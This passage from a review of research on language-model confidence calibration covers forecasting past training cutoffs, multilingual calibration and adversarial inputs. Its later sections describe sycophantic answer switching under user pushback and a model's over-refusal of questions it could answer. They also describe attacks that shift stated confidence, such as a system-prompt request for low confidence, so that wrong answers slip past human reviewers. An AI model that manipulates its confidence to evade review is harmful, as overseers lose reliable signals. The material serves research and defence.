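| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | July 2025 | 0.196 | 0.186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | January 2026 | 0.220 | 0.189 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.211 | 0.192 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | October 2023 | 0.231 | 0.210 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | October 2023 | 0.264 | 0.234 |

Always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.216 in the later period. The Claude models beat that by 0.024 to 0.033, the larger Qwen model roughly matched it, and the smaller one did worse. Newer Claude versions did no better than older ones.

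Unlike on Metaculus, the scores didn't get worse in the later period. That period starts before the training cutoffs of three of the four Claude models, so their training data may have included some of the outcomes. But leaked outcomes probably don't explain much, because the fourth model, Opus 4.1, had the best score. More surprisingly, the scores on the earlier questions were about 0.2, nearly twice the 0.11 on Metaculus, and showed little sign that the models remembered the outcomes.

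The most likely explanation is that most Polymarket questions are obscure. The site has settled more than 600,000 of them, and few can have had much press coverage. Other results from both studies support this, because they indicate that a cutoff matters most for events that many people wrote about. On Metaculus, the gap that remained after models were told to ignore later knowledge was largest for geopolitics (0.111) and smallest for business figures (0.010). On Polymarket, heavily traded questions were no harder for the Claude models than lightly traded ones in the earlier period, but they were harder in the later period.

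The gain over the base rate doesn't measure calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. Opus 4.1 could have gained its 0.033 entirely from telling them apart, with perfect calibration, or it could have gained 0.043 that way and lost 0.010 because its forecasts were typically off by 10 percentage points.

### Scientific results

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) directly compares models' calibration on results published before and after their cutoffs. Its questions are based on 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026. Some asked whether a stated result would appear by a certain date, and others asked the same about an altered version that the source paper didn't support. Models also had to pick which of four methods worked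 and predict the month of publication. The table gives the ECE for three models, without web search, on a sample of 500 results, split by whether the result was published before or after the model's cutoff.

| Question | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will this happen? (real result) | 0.109 → 0.152 | 0.401 → 0.448 | 0.215 → 0.221 |
| Will this happen? (altered result) | 0.338 → 0.211 | 0.187 → 0.193 | 0.497 → 0.564 |
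| Which method? | 0.040 → 0.041 | 0.074 → 0.040 | 0.252 → 0.332 |
| Which month? | 0.321 → 0.339 | 0.311 → 0.251 | 0.497 → 0.278 |

Calibration error was higher after the cutoff in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but never by more than 0.08, and the largest change was a decrease. Calibration depended much more on the kind of question. GPT-5.4 and Claude were well calibrated when choosing a method but badly calibrated when predicting whether a result would appear.

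This is weaker evidence than it seems that models stay calibrated on unfamiliar material, because the results from before their cutoffs were mostly new to them too. Across all the yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-5.4's accuracy was about 50% on results from before its cutoff and 49% on results from after it.

The yes-or-no figures also depend on each model's tendency to favour one answer. The correct answer was always "yes" for a real result and "no" for an altered one, so a model that leans towards "no", as Claude does, looks badly calibrated on real results and much better on altered ones. GPT-5.4 leans towards "yes" and showed the opposite pattern on results from before its cutoff. Web search made this clearer. For results after the cutoff, GPT-5.4's error with search fell from 0.152 to 0.039 on the real ones and rose from 0.211 to 0.527 on the altered ones. In one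 case, GPT-5.4 found the right paper on metal catalysts and answered "yes", but overlooked a limit on particle size that Wu and colleagues had added to the question.

The task is possible, at least for results in AI. In a test by Wu and colleagues, people got 73% of 100 yes-or-no questions right, while GPT-4o got 52.5% with the same background documents. The people were told to skip any results they recognised, but many results were already public when they were recruited, so memory may explain some of their advantage.

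### Whether models know where their knowledge ends

A model could stay calibrated after its cutoff by recognising that a question is too recent and lowering its confidence or declining to answer. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. On questions about events after the last measured drop in performance, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o declined 99% of the time, Grok-4 77%, GPT-OSS-120B 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%. Gemma's answers about these events averaged 0.14 out of 2, so most of the answers it did give were wrong.

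Models can also refuse too often. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about the latest events, but also 47% of those about the preceding period, which it still knew a fair amount about. These rates come from a prompt that invites refusal, and they don't measure how confident a model would be if it had to answer.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, compared what models know about dated facts with what they claim to know. They collected 2,226 American economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. In one test, a model had to pick the right value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with "I know this value" and once with "I do not know this value" and a guess. They measured overall accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, keeping all the interest-rate decisions but only the figures and prices that a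 model couldn't get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Share of facts it claimed to know | Accuracy when it claimed to know | Accuracy when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

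GPT-5's claims to know a fact dropped at almost exactly the same point as its accuracy, after the third quarter of 2024, and it answered "don't know" for every later fact. It claimed far too little knowledge of earlier facts, answering "don't know" for 46% of them and then getting 75% of those right. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person who half-remembers a share price can pick it out of four options and still honestly say they don't know it. A choice between "know" and "don't know" can't express 75% confidence, so the test shows that the claims are a poor way to filter out wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how well calibrated a stated probability would have been.

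Llama 3.3 70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy on these facts fell to chance after mid-2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge of them up to early 2023, seven quarters later. Its knowledge of news also first drops in early 2023, according to Pęzik and colleagues. The model may be applying one cutoff to every kind of fact, although its knowledge of monthly financial figures ends well before its knowledge of headlines.

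A single instruction can also change claims like these with little effect on accuracy. When the prompt told GPT-5 to answer as if the date were the end of the month before each figure, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%.

Facts that change after the cutoff cause a further problem, because the model may be highly confident in an answer that was right when it was trained, such as the name of a football team's former coach. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether signals from six fairly small models could separate facts that had changed since the cutoff from facts that hadn't. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Measures of uncertainty, consistency and correctness had an AUROC of 0.49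 to 0.56, close to chance. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activations reached 0.80 to 0.93.

A model can't have recorded events from after its training, so the classifier is probably picking up signs that a fact was likely to change, such as a type of job with high turnover, unless some training data were newer than the assumed cutoffs. When only 20% of the facts could be checked, the classifier found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for a rule based on how often such facts change, so turnover alone doesn't fully explain its performance. The test measured whether a fact had changed, not whether the model's answer was wrong, so the near-chance scores for confidence don't mean that it is useless for spotting errors in general. They do suggest that searching the web only when confidence is low will miss many outdated answers.

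### Unsolved mathematics

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested whether a model could predict its own success on open mathematical problems. Forecasting tests, by contrast, cover events outside the model's control. In August 2026 they asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis, which studies curved shapes using differential equations. Each had to be one that the model estimated it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving in one or two sessions, and the model gave a probability for each. Copies of the model then worked on the problems until 1 September, using web search and computational tools. A proof counted only if a computer had checked it.

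Thirteen of the 100 problems had to be removed. Eight had already been solved, including five that the model had listed as open, and five had faulty or unclear statements, so a list of open problems needs checking before it can serve as a test of novelty. The forecasts for the remaining 87 averaged 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions, but the model solved nine.

| Forecast | Problems | Average forecast | Solved | Share solved |
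|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 4.8% |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 17.6% |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 37.5% |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0% |

The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351. Forecasting 50% for every problem would have given a Brier score of 0.25, and forecasting the true success rate of 10.3% would have given 0.09. Solving nine open problems in three weeks is impressive, but the forecasts were far too high in every band. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often treated a promising reduction as a full proof. For instance, it reduced the problem it had forecast at 90% to a set of inequalities that it couldn't prove.

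The forecasts were more useful for ranking the problems, with an AUROC of 0.714. Of the 17 problems rated 0.75 or higher, four were solved (23.5%), compared with five of the rest (7.1%). But this result is uncertain because five of the nine solved problems fall into two groups, one of two problems and one of three, each solved by a single idea. That leaves about six separate successes. Even if all nine were independent, a standard formula would give a 95% interval of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC. The links between problems make the true uncertainty larger, so it is hard to rule out that the ranking was no better than chance.

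The finding of overconfidence is much more secure, since luck can't plausibly explain nine solutions when 54 were expected. Letting the model choose the problems doesn't alone explain the gap either. *Humanity's Last Exam* kept questions that models had got wrong, which makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Khaitan and colleagues instead selected problems by the model's forecasts, and a calibrated forecaster should pass that test because calibration has to hold at every level of confidence.

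However, asking for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance of success may have inflated the forecasts. If the model could think of only 30 such problems, it could reach 100 only by overrating another 70. Nearly half of the forecasts were between 0.50 and 0.59, as would be expected if the model had overrated problems just enough to include them. That would not explain why it solved only three of the eight problems it rated between 0.80 and 0.89. Asking for forecasts on a list chosen by mathematicians would remove the pressure to overrate problems, and would also test forecasts below 0.50, which this study excluded.

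Whether a problem stays unsolved also depends on how much effort goes into it. The campaign had no fixed budget for each problem, and other people's work settled three of the 87 after the forecasts, so some of the failures were on problems within reach. All the results come from one model in one field. Success was also rare, and the hard-easy effect predicts overconfidence in that case even on familiar problems. To find out how much of the 51-point gap comes from novelty, researchers could turn off web search and have the model forecast its success on problems that were solved after its training cutoff and are about as difficult as the open ones.

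## Comparisons across languages

Researchers can vary familiarity without changing the subject by asking a model the same questions in several languages. A geography question has the same answer in English and in Yoruba, but models are trained on far more English than Yoruba, a low-resource language (one with little text available for training).

If a model is less well calibrated on questions translated into Yoruba than on the English originals, the subject can't be the cause. The three main alternatives are that accuracy falls while confidence stays the same, that confidence becomes less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, or that bad translations cause right answers to be marked wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 English questions, 60 at 90% confidence and 40 at 50%, and is perfectly calibrated, so it gets 74 right. It answers the translated questions with the same confidences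 but gets only 50 right, so its average confidence is 24 percentage points higher than its accuracy.

| | Right at 90% (of 60) | Right at 50% (of 40) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 54 | 20 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy falls at both confidence levels | 42 | 8 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Confidence no longer ranks answers | 30 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Bad translations spoil about a third of the right answers | 36 | 14 | 0.24 | 0.62 |

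ECE is the same in all three translated cases, so it can't distinguish them. AUROC barely changes if accuracy falls at every confidence level, but it drops to 0.5 if confidence no longer ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Bad translations also lower AUROC, and the best way to detect them is to retranslate the same questions. Losing the ranking doesn't always raise ECE, since a model that gives every answer the same confidence can still be perfectly calibrated.

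### Early studies

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues fine-tuned two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, on English examples and tested them in other languages (*On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, 2022). On XNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, XLM-R had an ECE of 0.073 in English and an average of 0.133 in the other languages. Swahili had the highest, at 0.191.

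Calibration on XNLI was worse in languages with less pretraining text (a correlation of −0.80 between ECE and the logarithm of the amount of text). It was also worse in languages whose grammar is less similar to that of English (a correlation of −0.88 between ECE and similarity) and in those that share fewer word pieces with English (−0.85). These properties tend to occur together (German, for example, has plenty of text and resembles English), so 14 languages are too few to separate their effects.

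Yang, Dan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs*, found a similar gap in five models of different types, including Llama 2. After fine-tuning on English examples, the models had to find answers in a passage. Their average ECE was 0.073 in English and 0.180 in 11 other languages, while accuracy fell from 68% to 44%.

Yang and colleagues cut mBERT's average ECE from 0.164 to 0.059 by adding 1,000 examples from five languages to an English training set roughly 100 times larger. They also compared two training sets of 59,574 examples, one all English and one that included machine translations into five languages. The mixed set lowered mBERT's average ECE from 0.122 to 0.056 but raised its ECE in English from 0.037 to 0.105. For another model, mT5, the mixed set lowered the average only from 0.233 to 0.210.

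### High- and low-resource languages

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight newer model families on MMMLU, a set of exam questions that people translated from English into 14 languages. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, whose tuning focused on English, and Aya Expanse 8B, designed for many languages.

| Model | Languages | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
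| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 61% | 0.046 | 0.804 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 other high-resource languages | 45% | 0.238 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 low-resource languages | 36% | 0.230 | 0.611 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | English | 57% | 0.207 | 0.747 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 8 other high-resource languages | 51% | 0.247 | 0.704 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 6 low-resource languages | 38% | 0.296 | 0.652 |

AUROC falls along with accuracy in both models, but Llama's ECE is about as high in German or Korean as in low-resource languages. Aya is overconfident in every group, while Llama is underconfident outside English, with an average confidence of 34.5% and an accuracy of 41.2%.

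Some of Llama's underconfidence may come from how Zhou and colleagues measured it. Its average confidence in Chinese was 23.2%, but the highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 25%, so the model must have given some probability to tokens other than the four option letters. Llama's accuracy in Chinese was also below the 25% expected from guessing, and Mistral 7B got only 0.1% of the Bengali questions right. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration where accuracy is at or below chance, but their averages include such cases. When they had Llama write out a letter instead, its ECE was 0.067 in English and 0.122 in the other languages.

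A low ECE can also be misleading. On Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, Llama's ECE was 0.024 in West Central Oromo and 0.040 in English. But its AUROC was 0.531 in Oromo and 0.879 in English. It got 32% of the Oromo questions right and gave nearly all its answers similarly low confidence.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into probabilities. Zhou and colleagues applied the same conversion to every layer and recorded the probability each gave to the model's final answer. Using an earlier layer changes the confidence but not the answer. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers before the last.

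They think English-dominated training shapes the last layer, for three reasons:

- Only English was best calibrated at the last layer.
- Earlier research found that the middle layers represent meaning in a form that many languages share, and that later layers adapt it to a particular language.
- Tuning after pretraining acts most directly on the output, and the models with the most English-centred tuning had the largest gaps between English and other languages.

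This is plausible, but none of it tests the cause directly. The last layer could also look worse because it gives more probability to tokens other than the option letters. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to add up to 1 at every layer would help check this.

Whatever the cause, earlier layers gave better confidence. The table shows averages over all 15 languages on separate test questions.

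| Source of confidence | Llama ECE | Llama AUROC | Aya ECE | Aya AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.224 | 0.641 | 0.244 | 0.683 |
| Best single layer | 0.143 | 0.714 | 0.176 | 0.667 |
| Average of all layers better calibrated than the last | 0.118 | 0.739 | 0.131 | 0.686 |
| The same, with layers chosen for each language | 0.060 | 0.729 | 0.114 | 0.684 |

For Llama, using the earlier layers also improved the ranking of answers, which temperature scaling of the last layer could not have done. For Aya, it improved calibration but not ranking. Choosing layers for each language requires access to the model's internals and labelled examples in that language. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 examples per language, but using 500 led to nearly the same choice of layers.

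The method also worked on maths problems where the model wrote out its reasoning. With layers chosen on separate data, Llama's ECE fell from 0.384 to 0.193 outside English but rose from 0.148 to 0.181 in English.

### When accuracy falls faster than confidence

The clearest evidence that confidence falls less than accuracy outside English comes from models that are still fairly accurate in other languages. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each option in decisions such as which tool to use or whether a message is harmful. On matching items in 13 languages, accuracy averaged 3.5 points lower than in English, while confidence averaged only 1.8 points lower. AUROC fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.867.

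Even this modest lag affects users. Du and colleagues set each model's confidence threshold so that 95% of the answers it accepted in English were right. At the same threshold, only 90.0% of accepted answers in Tamil were right, which doubles the error rate. Accuracy in Tamil fell by an average of 15.4 points in models based on Qwen3.8, but only 4.0 points in those based on Gemma 4. Before any tuning for these decisions, Gemma 4's accuracy was 2.8 points lower outside English, but its confidence was 0.2 points higher.

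In *MLINGCONF*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024) translated four English datasets into Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai and averaged three confidence measures. GPT-3.5's AUROC barely changed between English (0.687) and Thai (0.679), but its ECE rose from 0.230 to 0.411. On questions about a particular country's culture, society or geography, however, the models did best in that country's language, so familiarity depends on the combination of subject and language.

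*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models more confident, but not more accurate, in low-resource languages that were absent from the tuning data. Label smoothing reduced this overconfidence.

### When confidence stops ranking answers

The ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones by confidence degrades much more in languages the models know poorly. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven models on 500 exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of token-probability confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. Accuracy in the African languages was half that in English, and ECE was 0.19 higher.

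Grimbly then checked how much of the AUROC gap came from difficulty, rating each English question by the error rates of up to 5,226 other models. Weighting the hard English questions more heavily, until English accuracy matched accuracy in the African languages, shrank the gap from 0.216 to 0.001. But when Grimbly compared the languages within groups of questions that were equally hard in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. Both results can hold because the models were still less accurate in the African languages in almost every group. The results show that ranking gets worse as accuracy falls, but not whether the models are also worse at judging their answers in these languages.

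Lucky guesses explain part of the decline, as they did on specialist medical questions. Qwen2.5 32B got 39% of the African-language questions right. If it guessed at random among the four options whenever it didn't know the answer, its AUROC could be at most about 0.74. The smallest Qwen2.5 model got 30% right, which lowers the limit to about 0.61.

On average, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages if it had to keep its error rate as low as in English. Ranking the same answers perfectly by confidence would raise this to 50.8%. Recalibrating in each language cut ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05 but did not change the share of questions a model could answer.

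Together, the studies suggest that the main problem where accuracy falls only a little is that confidence doesn't fall as much as accuracy, while the main problem where the model is close to guessing is that its confidence poorly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How much translation matters

Du and colleagues tested the effect of translation by giving models the same items in English, in a human translation and in a translation by a language model.

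| Test | English accuracy | Human translation | Model translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belebele | 98.8% | 94.1% | 97.7% |
| XNLI | 91.2% | 81.2% | 87.1% |

The model translations removed about three quarters of the accuracy gap on Belebele and three fifths on XNLI. They also reduced overconfidence. Errors in the human translations could explain this, but Du and colleagues think that model translations are easier because they stay closer to the English wording. Bilingual readers could determine which explanation is right by checking whether the correct answer still follows from each version. If Du and colleagues are right, tests that use model translations understate how badly calibrated models are on text that people write.

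Translation errors explain little of the Thai result from Xue and colleagues. Their linguists accepted 194 of 200 sampled Thai translations from the four datasets. If the six rejected translations turned right answers into wrong ones, they would raise ECE by at most about 0.03, and the observed increase was 0.18. However, Xue and colleagues marked the answers by matching text, which can count a correct name as wrong if its Thai spelling differs from the answer key.

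Grimbly machine-translated the African-language questions back into English. This closed about a quarter of the AUROC gap at equal English difficulty, so reading the African language causes at least some of the gap. Errors in either translation may have hidden a larger effect.

### Stated confidence

Stated confidence is often worse calibrated than token-probability confidence in low-resource languages. In the African languages, Grimbly measured an ECE of 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities, while in English the two were about equal. All the prompts were in English, so the results might differ with instructions in the same language as the question. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared seven languages on multiple-choice questions and also found that token probabilities were best calibrated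 and stated numbers worst, with agreement confidence and verbal expressions of certainty in between.

When the model writes a long answer, its stated confidence can instead be better calibrated than its token probabilities. On the maths problems from Zhou and colleagues, Llama's average ECE outside English was 0.238 for stated confidence and 0.429 for the geometric mean of its token probabilities. In Bengali, where it solved 14% of the problems, the figures were 0.304 and 0.733. One likely reason is that the geometric mean covers the whole solution, so it can be high when the wording is predictable but the result is wrong.

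### Passing questions to a larger model

Some systems save money by giving each question to a small model first and passing it to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. If confidence stayed high in a language where the small model often fails, too few questions in that language would reach the larger model.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested this with three pairs of models on three datasets in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The small models had 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and the larger ones 3 to 4 billion. They measured confidence as the difference between the probabilities of the top two options, and sent the half of all questions with the lowest confidence to the larger model.

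| Language | Share sent to larger model | Accuracy | Accuracy if half of each language's questions go to the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.0% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
| Bangla | 53.0% | 49.1% | 48.5% |
| Hindi | 50.9% | 51.9% | 51.6% |
| Urdu | 52.1% | 47.9% | 47.6% |

A shared threshold lowered accuracy in English, because the small models were more confident in English and answered more of the questions themselves instead of passing them to the larger model. Accuracy rose slightly in the other languages, so the average was almost the same with or without the shared threshold. Accuracy was still far higher in English, and arguably such a system should send more questions from weaker languages to the larger model.

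The averages hide large differences between languages. With Qwen3 on Belebele, the share of questions sent to the larger model varied by 30 percentage points. Bangla received the least help in three of the nine combinations of dataset and model pair, and Urdu in one.

Confidence was also sometimes a poor way to identify the errors that the larger model could fix. Its average AUROC was 0.705 on topic classification and 0.612 on reading comprehension, but 0.510 on a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. On that test, choosing questions at random worked about as well as using confidence for two of the three model pairs.

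## Altered and adversarial inputs

Researchers can change a question, or the text around it, in ways that leave the correct answer the same. The change may be a harmless rewording, extra material such as irrelevant documents or a user's objection, or text that an attacker has optimised to affect the model. Researchers then compare the model's responses with and without the change to see whether its answer changes and whether its confidence changes with it.

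| | Confidence stays high | Confidence falls |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays right | No harm | A user may reject a right answer |
| Answer becomes wrong | A user may accept a wrong answer | The fall warns the user |

### Rewording

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, studied how altered text affects stated confidence, mainly in Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5. They began with AdvGLUE, a public set of sentences that other researchers had altered to mislead language models. The alterations made the models less accurate, but average confidence fell by at most 5%.

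They also deleted words from questions, starting with the most important. The models changed their answers more often as more words were removed, but average confidence changed by less than 15% even with most of the question gone.

Rewording the instructions had a larger effect. When a second model paraphrased the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), Llama-3-8B's average confidence rose by 25 percentage points in one test, and GPT-3.5's fell by 21 in another. Stated confidence seems to depend too much on the wording of the prompt rather than on the question. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities depend on the prompt in a similar way.

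### Buried evidence and misleading documents

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested whether models become less confident when evidence is harder to find. Six leading models used tools to search a synthetic collection of financial documents and answer 41 questions about it. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in the clean condition and the whole collection in the buried condition. Each model attempted every question three times per condition. The average confidences below combine the confidence bands that Sánchez reports.

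| Model | Condition | Accuracy | Average confidence | Answers at 90% or more | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Clean | 82.9% | 98.5% | 100% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Buried | 78.9% | 97.7% | 96% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Clean | 89.4% | 91.8% | 79% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Buried | 77.9% | 88.2% | 69% | 88.9% |

Confidence fell less than accuracy in all six models. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly varied, so it was little help in identifying likely errors. Claude Fable 5's confidence was more useful. In the buried condition, 62% of the answers it gave with less than 90% confidence were correct, compared with 89% of those it gave with at least 90% confidence.

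Some errors occurred because a model used up its search budget and had to answer with whatever it had found. This happened to GPT-5.6 Sol 25 times in the buried condition, and 14 of those answers were wrong. The model gave confidence below 90% only five times in the whole condition, so at least 20 of these 25 answers had confidence of 90% or higher.

Very low confidence was a good but rare sign of a wrong answer. Across the six models, only one of the 25 buried-condition answers with confidence below 60% was right. But 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence were at 80% or higher.

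Grading errors and two defective questions make these figures less certain. The grader sometimes rejected correct answers because of how they were written, such as a date in a different format. Under a provisional regrading, the share of wrong answers at 80% confidence or higher fell from 72% to about 50%. Without the two defective questions, the fall in accuracy was clearly larger than chance only for Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so burying the evidence may not have made GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 less accurate. GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points overconfident even in the clean condition, although grading errors may account for part of that gap.

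Misleading documents can do more damage than irrelevant ones. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found on four benchmarks that contradictory or irrelevant search results tend to make models more overconfident in the confidence they state. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) gave four models a retrieved sentence that did not contain the answer. In the worst case, this turned 70% of a model's right answers wrong.

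### Pushback from users

A user who disagrees with an answer also adds material to the conversation. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three open models factual questions, then tried to persuade them to change their answers. The table gives the ECE for four confidence signals, averaged over the three models and three datasets.

| Confidence signal | ECE before persuasion | ECE after persuasion |
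|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.173 | 0.281 |
| Probability of "True" when the model judges its answer | 0.276 | 0.339 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.256 | 0.293 |
| Stated confidence | 0.295 | 0.403 |

Calibration got worse for every signal. Agreement confidence changed least, but it was already poorly calibrated and ended up about as well calibrated as the answer's token probability. It also doesn't protect against misleading text, because every sample responds to the same text and may repeat the same mistake.

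For Llama 3.1 8B, token-probability confidence sometimes rose after the persuasive message, and in 24% of the conversations where it rose, the model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to estimate confidence from a model's internal activations over several turns. Its estimates had an ECE below 0.10 after persuasion in every test. The method requires labelled conversations for training and access to the model's internals.

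A persuasive message can contain both an objection and a suggested answer. Tran tested the two separately and found that the suggested answer accounted for most of the effect. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong answers on TriviaQA that it kept when asked again. Asking more times corrected two of them and starting a new chat corrected none, but supplying the right answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the wording. An objection without an alternative rarely corrected errors and caused some right answers to change, so telling a model that it is wrong is a poor way to check an answer.

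The confidence signals also disagreed within the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell during the conversation, even when accuracy was steady or rising, while its token-probability confidence often rose. The probability of "True" barely changed, except that it fell by 0.85 on average when a suggested wrong answer replaced a right one. A drop that large would warn a user, but this result comes from one model and 200 questions. Zhang and colleagues found that the ECE of the same signal, for the same model on TriviaQA, rose from 0.314 to 0.383 after persuasion.

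A model that was nearly undecided has good reason to be easily swayed, so changing an answer under pressure is not always a fault. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often models switch to a newly suggested wrong option with how uncertain they were beforehand, and finds that uncertainty causes some of the switching. For calibration, the worrying case is a model that switches and is then as confident in the new answer as it was in the old one.

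### Text optimised to lower confidence

Obadinma and Zhu also ran automated searches for small edits that lower stated confidence while roughly preserving a question's meaning. They used 200 questions each from MedMCQA (medical exam questions), TruthfulQA, and StrategyQA (questions that require several steps of reasoning). The table shows averages across the three datasets and the four ways they asked for confidence.

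| Model | Edits to the question | Fall in average confidence (points) | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 5.8 | 22.2% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 7.6 | 42.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 4.7 | 26.6% | 61.5% |
| GPT-4o | Synonyms, swaps and deletions | 4.8 | 13.3% | 32.5% |

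The average falls look small because the attack failed to lower confidence on many questions. In the second row, confidence fell on 42.5% of the questions, by an average of 17.6 points. The largest average fall for any combination of model, dataset and prompt was about 30 points.

The reported share of right answers that changed is as high as 100%, but one of these 100% figures covers only a handful of answers. The percentages imply that Llama-3-8B got just 7 of the 200 TruthfulQA questions right when it reasoned step by step, compared with 126 when it answered directly. This gap suggests a fault in how its answers were extracted from its output.

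Lowering a model's confidence does not always worsen its calibration. In the 24 tests on each of the larger models, the attacks raised ECE in 16 for GPT-4o and 10 for Llama-3-70B. In the other tests, the attack often brought an overconfident model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

On StrategyQA, the attacks cut Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence from 43% to between 20% and 27%, while its average token-probability confidence rose from 92% to between 93% and 96%. On the medical questions, both fell by a few points. The attacks targeted only stated confidence, so these results don't show that token probabilities are harder to attack. They also don't cover agreement confidence, because this study's "self-consistency" score averages stated confidences.

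### Changing confidence without changing the answer

An attack that changes only a model's confidence is a separate threat, because checks on accuracy can't detect it. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 correctly at 90% confidence and 20 wrongly at 60%. The system sends every answer below 75% confidence to a human reviewer, so users receive 80 answers, all correct. An attacker then raises the confidence of the 20 wrong answers to 90% and lowers that of 20 correct ones to 60%. The model's accuracy, its average confidence and the number of answers sent to users stay the same, but the reviewer now checks 20 correct answers and a quarter of the answers users receive are wrong.

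An attacker could also lower the model's confidence on every input, which would overwhelm the people who check low-confidence answers, or raise it on every input, so that no answers reach them. Obadinma and Zhu give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to pick out relevant past cases for closer reading. Someone who tampered with the case database could push the model's confidence in the important cases below the threshold for selection.

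Research on attacks against confidence estimates began with classifiers. Galil and El-Yaniv showed in 2021 that an attacker could disrupt a network's uncertainty estimates without harming its accuracy, and Emde and colleagues later worked on bounding how much an attack can damage calibration. An attacker who wants to keep a classifier's answer the same can lower the top option's probability only until another option overtakes it. A language model's stated confidence has no such limit because the model writes it separately from the answer.

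When Obadinma and Zhu allowed only edits to the input that left the answer unchanged, average confidence fell by 9.2 points for Llama-3-8B and 5.0 for GPT-3.5. Without that restriction, the same kind of attack lowered it by 10.2 and 5.1 points, so nearly all of the effect was possible without changing the answer. In one test, adding a request for a low confidence score to the system prompt lowered GPT-3.5's average confidence by 29 points and changed only 5.6% of its correct answers.

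Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise confidence because they reasoned that it was already too high for attacks to increase it much. With images, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) both raised and lowered confidence without changing the answer.

### Why most of the defences failed

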